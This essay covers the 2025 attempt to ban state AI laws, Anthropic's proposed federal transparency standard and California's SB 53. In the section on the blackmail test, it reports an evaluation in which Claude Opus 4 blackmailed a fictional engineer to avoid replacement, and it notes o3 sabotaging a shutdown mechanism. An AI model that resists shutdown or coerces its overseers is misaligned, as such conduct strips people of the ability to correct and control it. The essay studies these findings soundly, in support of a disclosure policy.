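# Anthropic's case for a federal AI transparency standard instead of a ban on state AI laws

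## The proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws and its defeat in the Senate

In 2025 the United States Congress considered barring the states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. The proposal, generally known as the moratorium, was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending bill central to President Donald Trump's legislative programme. The House of Representatives passed the bill with the moratorium in it on 22 May, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on 1 July. Congress had no comprehensive AI law at the time, so most existing AI laws were state laws. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, criticised the proposal. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the New York Times that the largest AI developers should be required nationally to disclose how they test their models and limit the risks.

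### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law on the same matter. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Congress can preempt state law expressly, by writing into a statute that states may not do something. Courts can also infer preemption when federal rules are so pervasive that they leave no room for state ones, or when a state law conflicts with a federal law or obstructs its purpose (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, *Federal Preemption*, 2023).

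How far states can regulate depends on whether Congress sets a floor or a ceiling. Under a federal floor, states may set stricter requirements than Congress does but not weaker ones. ChangeLab Solutions, a public-health law organisation, gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which overrides state pollution standards weaker than the federal one and leaves stricter standards in place. According to a one-page guide from Duke University (2022), Congress usually creates a floor by expressly preempting state law and then adding a savings clause, which preserves stricter state laws. Under a federal ceiling, states may not go beyond the federal requirement.

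Both arrangements normally presuppose a federal requirement, but the moratorium included none. A company freed from Colorado's AI law would not have had to obey a federal AI law in its place, so the moratorium was something like a ceiling set at zero for rules aimed specifically at AI. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, objects that the moratorium would have blocked state laws whether or not they conflicted with federal law, and argues that this strained the constitutional limits on preemption.

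Frazier and Thierer (2025), who supported the moratorium, point out in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* that Congress had preempted state laws before without substituting new rules. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 barred state laws that kept any company from offering telecommunications services, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from imposing multiple or discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce. In both cases, they argue, general law continued to cover the harms. Both precedents are narrower than the moratorium, which would have suspended nearly every state rule written for AI. The 1996 act dealt with entry to a market that already had a federal regulator, and the 1998 act dealt with taxes.

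### What the House passed

The moratorium, section 43201(c) of the House bill, would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years after enactment from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reproduces the definitions in full. The bill defined an automated decision system as any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI whose score, classification or recommendation would "materially influence or replace human decision making". This definition could cover fairly ordinary statistical software as well as chatbots.

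The bill made an exception for state laws whose primary purpose and effect was to remove obstacles to AI or to streamline permits and procurement in its favour. It also allowed substantive requirements if federal law imposed them, or if a generally applicable law imposed them in the same way on comparable non-AI systems, and it allowed reasonable, cost-based fees on equal terms. Frazier and Thierer present these as separate ways for a state law to survive, but the drafters joined them with "and". Read literally, the bill required a law to satisfy all of them at once, so an even-handed consumer law would also have needed the promotion of AI as its main purpose. A court might well have avoided that result, for instance by finding that a general consumer law does not regulate AI, but the drafting left the question to litigation.

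Another exception covered any provision with a criminal penalty. House Republicans added it shortly before the floor vote, along with the words about interstate commerce. According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, a committee spokesperson said the changes came from talks with consumer protection groups and were meant to preserve enforcement against child sexual abuse material. The exception did not cover civil remedies, so it was unclear whether a victim could still sue under state law over a sexual deepfake, even though the state could prosecute the person who spread it.

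Staff for Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, listed the laws at risk in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. They named Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, California's rules on disclosing training data, state and city bans on rent-setting algorithms, and civil penalties for election deepfakes in Arizona. They added Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects a person's voice from imitation, as a law the moratorium might also reach. Cantwell led the opposition and had an incentive to read the clause broadly, but the definitions support most of the list. States could still have passed AI laws, but her staff doubted that many would if they could not enforce them.

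### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

The House passed the whole bill 215–214. In the Senate, the moratorium faced a procedural obstacle that the House does not have, because the bill was moving through budget reconciliation, an expedited process for changes in spending and revenue. Senators can block an ordinary bill by prolonging debate unless 60 of the 100 vote to end it. Reconciliation limits debate, so the bill needed only a simple majority, and Republicans held 53 seats.

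Reconciliation bills are subject to the Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd, which keeps out "extraneous" matter. Any senator may challenge a provision under the rule, and waiving it takes 60 votes. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on procedure, reviews the text beforehand. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) sets out six tests, two of which the moratorium risked failing. A provision fails if it doesn't change spending, revenue, or the terms on which the government spends or collects money. It also fails if its budgetary effects are "merely incidental" to its policy effects.

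Under the Senate's Byrd rule, a provision's wording can matter as much as its substance. In 2015 Republicans tried to use reconciliation to repeal the requirement that most Americans hold health insurance. The parliamentarian advised that repeal broke the rule because its effect on policy far outweighed even the very large savings. The Senate then kept the requirement in law but cut the tax penalty for ignoring it to zero, and the parliamentarian accepted that as an adjustment to revenue.

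Fortune (2025) reported in May that even Bernie Moreno of Ohio, a Republican senator sympathetic to a single national rule, was unsure the House ban could get through Senate procedure. On 5 June the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by the Republican Ted Cruz of Texas, published a new text that replaced the outright ban with a funding condition. According to Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025), states would have to pause their AI rules to receive a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure. The money would go through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, an existing $42.45 billion federal scheme to extend internet access. The Byrd rule allows this kind of condition on a grant.

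The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, cleared this version on the weekend of 21 June. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) calls her ruling a surprise. Within days she reopened the question because senators disagreed about whether the money at stake was the new $500 million, as Cruz said, or the whole $42 billion, as Democrats said.

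Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, agreed with the Democrats' reading of the text. One subsection tied the pause only to new money, but another let the Commerce Department withdraw "grant funds" from any state that broke the pause, regardless of when it had awarded them. A state that took a small share of the $500 million and later enforced an AI law that the pause covered could therefore lose its entire broadband allocation. They also thought private companies could probably sue to block enforcement of a state's AI law, which would make the pause look much more like a ban than a grant condition.

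On 27 June MacDonough allowed the provision on condition that it applied only to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Cruz said the issue was settled. Arnold and Bullock argued in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025) that the draft still had both defects on the afternoon of 30 June, hours before the decisive vote.

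### The opposition and the failed compromise

By then the ban had many opponents, many of them Republicans. On 3 June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states wrote to Congress opposing the House version. Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers' Request to Oppose AI Preemption* counts 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent among them. Forty state attorneys general also objected. Groups representing states, cities and counties did the same in a joint letter of 26 June, published by NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers.

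The next day, 17 Republican governors asked congressional leaders to strip the provision. They praised the rest of the bill and endorsed Trump's aim of American dominance in AI, but they objected that Congress would suspend working protections and leave people waiting for "some as-yet-unwritten regulations to come from Congress". Those protections included Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and Utah's rule that businesses disclose when a customer is dealing with AI. The Republican governors (2025) also objected to "burying" such a measure in a budget bill without public debate.

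The moratorium also met opposition in the House. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill in May, said she had not known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no if she had. The House had passed the first version by a single vote and would have to approve any changes the Senate made.

Even if every Senate Democrat voted to strike the provision, the amendment needed four Republican votes, because with three the vote would tie and the amendment would fail. Josh Hawley of Missouri, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Rand Paul of Kentucky had come out against the moratorium, Paul because he considered it federal overreach. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had objected since May out of concern for her state's protections for recording artists. She was plausibly the fourth vote, which would explain why Cruz bargained with her.

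Blackburn announced a deal on the evening of Sunday 29 June. Communications Daily's *Senate Democrats Eye BEAD Reconciliation Amendments as Vote-a-Rama Begins* (2025) reported that states wanting a share of the $500 million would have to hold back their AI laws for five years instead of ten. The new text exempted generally applicable laws, including laws on deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. Those laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

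That qualification drew most of the criticism. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* describes the disagreement. The Institute for Law and AI, which published Bullock and Arnold's analyses, expected the phrase to cause lawsuits and leave the laws Blackburn wanted to protect at risk. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who favoured the moratorium, thought the longer list of exemptions made those laws safer. The Institute for Law and AI's concern seems better founded, because a law written to restrain AI companies nearly always burdens them, and a judge would have had to decide case by case how much burden was too much.

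The deal lasted less than a day. Blackburn withdrew late on Monday, saying that the provision could let large technology companies go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". On the Senate floor she listed the online privacy and AI bills that Congress had failed to pass and added, "you know who has passed it? It is our states." Andrews also reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that Cruz told the Senate Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement". Cruz partly blamed "outside interests" for its failure.

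### The 99–1 vote

Blackburn and Cantwell then offered an amendment to delete the provision. Its backers included Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican. The Senate adopted the amendment early on 1 July, during a 27-hour series of votes on amendments. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against. The Senate passed the rest of the bill 51–50 later that day, and Trump signed it on 4 July.

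The 99–1 vote does not show that 99 senators opposed overriding state AI laws. Cruz, who wrote the Senate provision, voted to remove it and urged his colleagues to do the same. He had suggested adopting the amendment by voice vote, which leaves no tally, and the votes were counted only because Blackburn asked for a recorded vote, as Axios reported that morning. Once the compromise had collapsed, senators who favoured preemption had nothing to gain by defending a provision that had already lost, in a bill that the leadership wanted finished by 4 July. Better evidence of resistance comes from the days before the vote, when enough Republicans objected to make Cruz willing to halve the moratorium's length to save it.

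Their reported reasons varied. Some thought their own states had valuable AI laws, some feared for popular broadband grants, and Paul objected to federal power as such. Blackburn opposed blocking the states only "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and online privacy, according to her statement reprinted in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025). Cantwell, too, spoke afterwards of working towards a national framework. So at least two of the amendment's sponsors were open to federal AI legislation, and Blackburn was open to preemption if federal protections came with it. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House committee where the moratorium began, promised to keep trying. By late November, Matsui (2025), a California Democrat in the House, was writing with colleagues to oppose any attempt to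 revive the moratorium in the annual defence bill.

There is no evidence that Anthropic brought about the moratorium's defeat. The account by Covington lawyers on Inside Privacy follows the provision from the House to the final vote without mentioning the company, and so do Andrews and Hendrix. Cantwell thanks no AI company in her announcement, Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. She names the governors, the attorneys general and organisations "from the Heritage Foundation to the Center for American Progress", one conservative and the other liberal. The technology companies that appear in the coverage are on the losing side. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) lists Microsoft and Meta among the firms that had made the moratorium a top priority. Blackburn,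 whose change of mind settled the matter, had stated her objection in May, before Amodei's article appeared. Anthropic may have had unrecorded influence, since private lobbying leaves few traces and Cruz's "outside interests" could mean almost anyone. On the public record, it was one of many opponents, and the senators who decided the outcome gave their own reasons.

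## The transparency standard that Amodei and Clark proposed

*Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported on 30 May that Anthropic was lobbying members of Congress against the moratorium, citing two people familiar with the matter. It said the lobbying had angered White House staff who worked on AI. Anthropic declined to comment. Albergotti doubted that the lobbying would make much difference, because the measure already faced high hurdles in Congress. On 5 June the New York Times published an opinion article by Amodei, which set out what he wanted instead of the moratorium.

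### The argument of the op-ed

According to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, Amodei called the motives of the moratorium's supporters "understandable", since a patchwork of inconsistent state laws might burden companies and weaken the United States in its competition with China. But he thought AI was advancing too fast for a ten-year freeze. He believed AI systems could fundamentally change the world within two years, and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". He also objected that Congress had no plan of its own, so a freeze would leave "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop".

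Amodei asked Congress and the White House to write a national transparency standard. AI developers would have to adopt and publish policies for testing their models, explain how they planned to reduce the risks, and disclose what they had done to make a model safe after seeing the test results. Congress could use the disclosures to decide whether it needed to do more. This request was narrower than the one he made in July 2023, when he urged a Senate committee to require testing and auditing of powerful models. It was also close to existing practice. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, Amodei noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published safety policies and gave independent researchers access to their systems, although no federal law required them to.

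Until a national standard was in place, states could pass their own laws, provided these were "narrowly focused on transparency and not overly prescriptive or burdensome". The national standard could later supersede those laws, so Amodei accepted a federal limit on state law. He and the moratorium's supporters both expected states to defer to the federal government eventually, but they disagreed about whether Congress had to pass its own AI rules first.

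The press reports of the op-ed leave unclear which state laws this ceiling would supersede. If it superseded only state disclosure laws for frontier developers, Colorado could keep its law on algorithmic discrimination and Tennessee its law on voice imitation. If it superseded every state AI law, those protections would disappear, and a federal rule about safety testing would not replace them. Amodei's point about speed also counts against a ceiling that Congress doesn't update. If Congress passed a disclosure law and then left it unchanged for ten years, the states would be nearly as constrained as under the moratorium. Amodei expected the disclosures to show Congress when to act, but Congress can have the information and still fail to pass a bill.

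Neil Chilson, a supporter of the moratorium, criticized the suggestion that states would keep to narrow disclosure laws. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* quotes his reply that the leading state proposals included audits and algorithmic assessments, and that some carried criminal penalties. This is a fair criticism of the interim arrangement, because Amodei could recommend restraint to state legislators, but nothing would require it of them until Congress preempted them.

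### The blackmail test

Amodei's most striking evidence was a test of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May. The testers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. They also instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the results from the model's system card, Anthropic's summary of its tests and safeguards. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing its values, and did so more often when they implied that the replacement had different values.

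In the op-ed, Amodei told this as a story about a user whose AI system threatens to forward evidence of an affair to his wife, and added, "This scenario isn't fiction." The model did produce the threats, but Anthropic's staff had invented the engineer, the affair and the company. Three weeks later Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, was more careful, telling a House committee that Anthropic had elicited the behaviour in "an extreme experimental situation" and had not yet seen it in the real world (Clark 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*). He said that models from every major AI laboratory behaved similarly in tests.

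Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Reason that the test was "very contrived". He pointed out that no one has to talk an AI system into shutting down, because its operator can simply turn it off. He was right about the scenario. The testers built it to draw the behaviour out, so the 84% rate they found doesn't show how often Claude would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. His point about the off switch is weaker, because a model that can send emails can do damage before anyone turns it off, and can use blackmail to put pressure on the person who controls the switch.

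The test supports only the limited claim that, under some conditions, a model with access to private information will choose a harmful tactic that nobody told it to use. Amodei compared such tests to wind-tunnel trials, which engineers also run under artificial conditions to find defects before an aircraft carries passengers. The comparison works less well for measuring defects than for finding them, because engineers know fairly precisely how wind-tunnel results carry over to flight, whereas Anthropic offered no way to estimate the risk to real users from a blackmail rate in a fictional office.

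For a disclosure law, it matters more that the public learned of the result because Anthropic chose to publish it. No federal law would have stopped the company from keeping it private. Outsiders can discover some such behaviour. Fortune (2025) reported that Palisade Research, an independent group, had found OpenAI's o3 model sabotaging a shutdown mechanism even after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown. But outside researchers can test only the models they can access, and they cannot see what a developer found before release. The blackmail test is therefore a reasonable argument for compulsory disclosure, though it has no bearing on whether Congress or the states should impose it.

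### Anthropic's July 2025 proposal

Anthropic published the details on 7 July, six days after the Senate removed the moratorium. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) describes a standard that could apply at federal, state or international level. Axios called transparency a "light-touch" approach to policy.

The duties would apply only to the largest frontier developers, identified by a combination of computing power, computing cost, performance in evaluations, annual revenue and research spending. Anthropic's example thresholds, which it had discussed internally, were annual revenue of around $100 million, or research or capital spending of around $1 billion a year. The spending threshold would cover a heavily funded laboratory that had nothing to sell yet, while a start-up below both figures would be exempt. Anthropic invited start-ups to comment on the thresholds and wanted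 lawmakers to review them periodically.

Each of these developers would have to explain in a written safety framework how it would assess and reduce "unreasonable risk" from its models. The framework would have to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, as well as harms from a model that acts autonomously in ways its developer did not intend. This minimum list omits cyberattacks, although Amodei had raised them in the op-ed. It also omits discrimination and deepfakes, which several of the state laws threatened by the moratorium covered.

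The developer would publish the framework on its website and certify that it was complying. When it released a model, it would also publish a system card summarising how it had tested the model, what it had found and what safeguards were needed. It would update the card if it substantially revised the model. Because the card would be due only at release, a developer could use a powerful model internally without publishing one.

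Developers could redact sensitive information from both documents. Some redaction is hard to avoid, since a full account of a test for knowledge of biological weapons might help someone build one. But a company could also cite sensitivity to withhold an embarrassing result, and Anthropic did not explain in its announcement who would check the redactions.

The proposal relies for enforcement on making it illegal for a developer to lie about its compliance with its own framework. Anthropic wanted this partly to protect whistleblowers. Existing protections often cover only employees who report a breach of the law, and a company that ignores a voluntary safety policy may not have broken any law. If lying about the policy were illegal, those protections would cover an employee who exposed the lie. Anthropic's July announcement did not specify the amount of the penalty. When Anthropic restated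 the proposal in December, it added that the law should forbid developers from punishing employees who raise concerns about violations.

None of these duties sets a level of safety that a model must reach. A developer would have to report that its model had done alarmingly well in a test of weapons knowledge, but the law would not stop it from releasing the model. Anthropic argued that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months. It thought agreement on better standards might take years and offered disclosure as an interim step. A legal duty would also prevent companies from quietly dropping their voluntary disclosures as their models became more powerful.

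The drawback is that each developer writes the rules by which others will judge it. A company is much less likely to be caught breaking a promise of "appropriate" testing than a promise to run a specific test before every release. Publication puts some pressure on developers to be specific, because journalists, customers and legislators can compare frameworks, but it is hard to know in advance how strong that pressure would be. Anthropic already followed most of the practices it wanted to make compulsory, so the law would have required little change from it, and critics have accused it of seeking rules that hurt its rivals. By June 2026 the company was asking Congress to require independent safety tests as well as disclosure, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026).

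### Clark's statements to Congress

On 25 June 2025, less than a week before the Senate vote, Clark testified to the House committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In his written testimony he asked for stronger controls on chip exports, more federal capacity to test AI models, and faster government adoption of AI. He did not ask for a disclosure law or discuss the moratorium.

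Clark complained about the secrecy of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had published no policy on testing its models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had asked a version of DeepSeek's R1 model 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, and it refused to answer four. Two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. This comparison is weak support for a transparency standard, because Congress would find it hard to enforce one against a company in China. It better supports Clark's actual request for a government body able to test foreign and domestic models.

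During questioning, Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked Clark whether there was a middle ground on the moratorium on state AI laws (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). "There must be a Federal solution here," Clark replied, and he suggested a framework built on transparency and better security at AI companies. He feared that without one, an accident or a case of misuse would bring "extreme overregulation that could damage this industry". Another witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, had just made the same argument about nuclear energy, where he thought lax early rules had led to an accident and then to excessive regulation.

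This was an openly commercial argument for regulation, which may have appealed to members wary of safety rules. It relied on a prediction about how politicians would react to a disaster, and neither witness offered much evidence for it beyond the nuclear example.

Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, worried that Congress would lose the chance to learn from the states if it stopped them from regulating, and he invited Clark to comment. Clark called a federal framework the ideal but said that without one "we should retain optionality to do something at the State level". Amodei also preferred a federal law, with state laws if Congress did not pass one.

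Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should be worried about the blackmail test. Clark told him not to worry, because AI companies do this kind of research and publish it. He then suggested looking for ways to make sure American companies keep publishing it. His reassurance holds only as long as the companies are willing to do so, which is a better argument for a legal duty to publish than anything in Clark's prepared testimony.

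In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to follow-up questions in September, Clark (2025) referred the committee to Anthropic's July proposal. But when Moulton asked what the committee could do, Clark again listed export controls and government adoption of AI, along with a permanent legal basis for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models. He probably emphasized these because the committee's remit was China. Clark made a plainer case for disclosure rules that same week, in support of a bill in California.

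### California's SB 53

California tried to regulate frontier models in 2024 with SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He then convened experts to recommend another approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced SB 53, which relied mainly on disclosure. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who had opposed SB 1047, praised the new bill's "respect for technical reality", according to AI News' *Anthropic backs California's AI safety bill SB 53, breaking with tech opposition*.

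In July, responding to the White House's AI Action Plan, Anthropic said that it would prefer a single national standard but would keep opposing attempts to block state measures "if the federal government fails to act". On 8 September it became the first large AI company to endorse California's SB 53, as KQED's *SF's Anthropic backs California AI safety bill after Newsom vetoed 1st attempt* reported. Clark wrote on X that the company had long preferred a federal standard, but that without one the bill was a "solid blueprint for AI governance that cannot be ignored", according to Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53*.

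The core of SB 53 closely resembles the July proposal. In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) explained that large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and release a report on catastrophic risk before deploying a powerful new model. They could be fined for breaking the commitments in their frameworks.

SB 53 also went beyond the July proposal. It would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and to give it confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from models they used only internally. Those summaries would partly close the gap left by a duty that begins at release. The bill would also protect whistleblowers who reported a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk, even if nobody had lied about a framework. Like the July proposal, it set no safety threshold that a model had to pass.

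Anthropic gave two main reasons for backing a state bill when it wanted a federal one. Powerful AI would keep advancing without "consensus in Washington", and competition might tempt developers to cut back their voluntary safety work and disclosures unless the law bound their rivals too. The second reason is also commercial, because a company that already publishes unflattering test results, such as those from the blackmail test, has an interest in making its competitors do the same. The argument can still be right, since a voluntary practice that loses a company customers is unlikely to last.

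Anthropic also thought the bill left gaps. The bill identified models by the computing power used to train them, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, and Anthropic warned that some powerful models might fall below it. The company wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and regulators to have the power to update the rules.

SB 53 became law on 29 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, saw it as a possible model for disclosure rules that would give policymakers evidence about AI risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* argues that the law in effect sets a national standard, because most major AI companies operate in California and are unlikely to keep different safety practices elsewhere.

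To comply, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework covering cyberattacks, weapons risks, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control over them. It kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, which may go further than the law requires or differ from it. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy presumably carries less legal risk, so a law that penalises broken commitments gives companies a reason to be selective about which commitments they place under it. Keeping the two documents separate does not show that Anthropic's compliance framework is weak.

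Anthropic kept asking for a federal law after California passed its own. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reported that Amodei repeated the request in October, after a public dispute between Clark and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI. In December the company said that a federal framework was now needed for consistency across the country, while it continued to support disclosure laws in other states. In a 2026 essay quoted by Fudan University, Amodei credited Anthropic with helping to pass SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Anthropic was therefore supporting state laws that it wanted a federal standard to replace. Amodei's op-ed had accepted such laws for as long as Congress had not acted.

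## The arguments for overriding state laws, and the replies

Cruz and several large technology companies wanted Congress to override state AI laws, as did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and David Sacks, a White House adviser and venture capitalist. The fullest arguments came from policy scholars, chiefly Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank; Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law; and Neil Chilson.

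Some of these scholars were open to some AI rules. Thierer told a House subcommittee in September 2025 that Congress could combine preemption with federal transparency requirements (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, 2025). At the same hearing, Frazier argued that states should keep regulating how people use AI (*Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, 2025).

### The cost of a patchwork

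Thierer warned that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending nationwide, over 130 of them in New York. His stronger argument is that a company selling nationally has to work out whether each state's law covers it, and state proposals define terms such as "high risk", "consequential decision" and even "artificial intelligence" differently. A large company can hire lawyers to do this, while a start-up may decide not to offer the product or not to enter the state. Some Democrats shared the worry. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, whose state had passed the broadest AI law in the country, asked Congress to preempt laws like it.

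Most state bills fail, however, and most of those that pass place no duties on AI companies. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) counted 1,136 AI-related bills by 21 November 2025, of which states had enacted 136. Of these laws, 65 dealt with deepfakes. Only 26 placed duties on private developers or users of AI systems, and most of those covered a single activity, such as health insurers' decisions or therapy chatbots. California's SB 53 was the only one written for the safety of frontier models.

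Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached a similar result in *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"*. He found that roughly 40% of the bills were not really about AI and doubted that more than about 40 proposals a year mattered for frontier development. According to the Consumer Federation of America (2025), Dean Ball also thought only a few dozen of the bills were substantive regulation.

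*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that states enacted 109 AI laws in 2026 by 1 July, slightly fewer than by the same date in 2025. Colorado repealed its broad law before it took effect and replaced it with a narrower one based on notice and disclosure. New York amended its frontier law, the RAISE Act, to match California's closely. Illinois legislators passed a third version, which adds yearly audits by outside firms. Frontier developers therefore faced little of a patchwork, since the two or three laws they had to deal with were built on the same template.

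Chatbot companies had more reason to object to state laws. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the start-up lobbying group Engine, counts at least a dozen new chatbot laws from that year's legislative sessions. Oregon's law lets individuals sue, and Tennessee's, by Engine's account, makes it a felony to knowingly train an AI system to provide emotional support. The cost argument is therefore strongest for chatbots, which Anthropic's proposal did not address, and weak for the frontier AI rules it covered.

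### One state's rules for the whole country

Thierer nevertheless put frontier models first on his list of subjects for Congress to preempt, because a state law about them can affect people in other states. Frazier explains that a developer trains its leading model once, over several months and at enormous cost, and then offers it everywhere. If California dictated how to train the model, the developer could not afford to make a separate one for California and would be unlikely to give up so large a market. It would therefore offer the model that met California's rules everywhere, and people in Ohio would use a model shaped by legislators they cannot vote out.

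This argument also has a constitutional version. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts have inferred from it that a state may not discriminate against commerce from other states or burden it excessively, even where Congress has passed no law. This doctrine is known as the dormant commerce clause. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) traces its use against state AI laws to an Andreessen Horowitz paper of September 2025. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, partly on this ground.

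The main obstacle is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs "confined in a cruel manner", wherever the farmer raised them. Since California imports most of its pork, the producers argued that the state was in effect regulating farms in other states. They lost 5–4. According to NYU's *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to California Law Alleged to Burden Out-of-State Industry* (2023), all nine justices rejected an "almost per se" rule against state laws with practical effects beyond the state's borders. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the doctrine targets laws that purposely discriminate against out-of-state economic interests.

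Frazier thinks AI differs from pork. "Whereas a pig is a pig," he told the subcommittee, a model trained to one state's requirements will differ from a model trained to another's. In *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* (2025), he adds that a farmer can keep some pigs to California's standard and raise the rest as before, but a developer cannot divide a training run by state. He is right about the technology, but it is less clear that the difference would win a case. SB 53 treats Californian and outside companies alike, and most of the leading developers are based in California, so a challenger would struggle to show discrimination. The challenger would probably have to rely on the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which weighs a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits. The justices produced no majority on how that test applied to the pork law, so it is hard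 to predict how courts would apply it to AI laws.

Frazier's argument also applies to rules about training, but a disclosure law doesn't tell developers how to train a model. A developer can publish one safety framework for the whole country. An early version of New York's RAISE Act came closer to what he fears, because it would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of deadly incidents. Even under that version, a developer could in principle have withheld a model from New York and released it elsewhere.

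Elon Musk's company xAI made the constitutional argument against Colorado's original law in 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* describes xAI's complaint that the law covered any AI system affecting even one Colorado resident. The Justice Department moved to join the case but based its own challenge on equal protection, passing up an early chance to press the commerce clause argument raised in the president's order.

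Congress can override a state law even if the law is constitutional, so the question of a state law's reach is also one of policy. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a Carnegie Endowment study of earlier technologies, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) accept that Congress sometimes has good reason to restrain a single state, but only if the state's rule is an outlier, is bad, and is likely to become the national standard. Their example is Vermont's labeling requirement for genetically modified food, which Congress replaced with a weaker federal requirement less than a month after Vermont's took effect.

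SB 53 may well have become a national standard, but it is no longer an outlier. OpenAI, which had opposed earlier bills of this kind, endorsed the Illinois version. Engine reports that OpenAI called the process a kind of "reverse federalism", in which a few large states set rules that companies then follow everywhere. Residents of the other states still have no vote on those rules. That is a good reason for Congress to write the rule itself, but not for a moratorium, which would have left residents of every state without a rule.

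### Competition with China

Thierer told the subcommittee that allowing a patchwork of state laws would be like "shooting ourselves in the foot" at the start of a race with China. Frazier argues that the United States needs the best models to detect cyberattacks and deepfakes and to respond to biological weapons, so a state law that slowed training would weaken everyone's defences. He notes that Cruz, a conservative Republican, and Polis, a Democrat, both worry about falling behind.

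This counts against a particular state law only if that law slows American developers appreciably. Neither man estimates in his testimony how much delay any state law would cause. Frazier concedes that one state's training rules might not harm American leadership, and he bases his case on the uncertainty. SB 53 requires a developer to prepare documents and report incidents. That work is small compared with a training run that, by Frazier's own figures, costs millions of dollars and perhaps billions.

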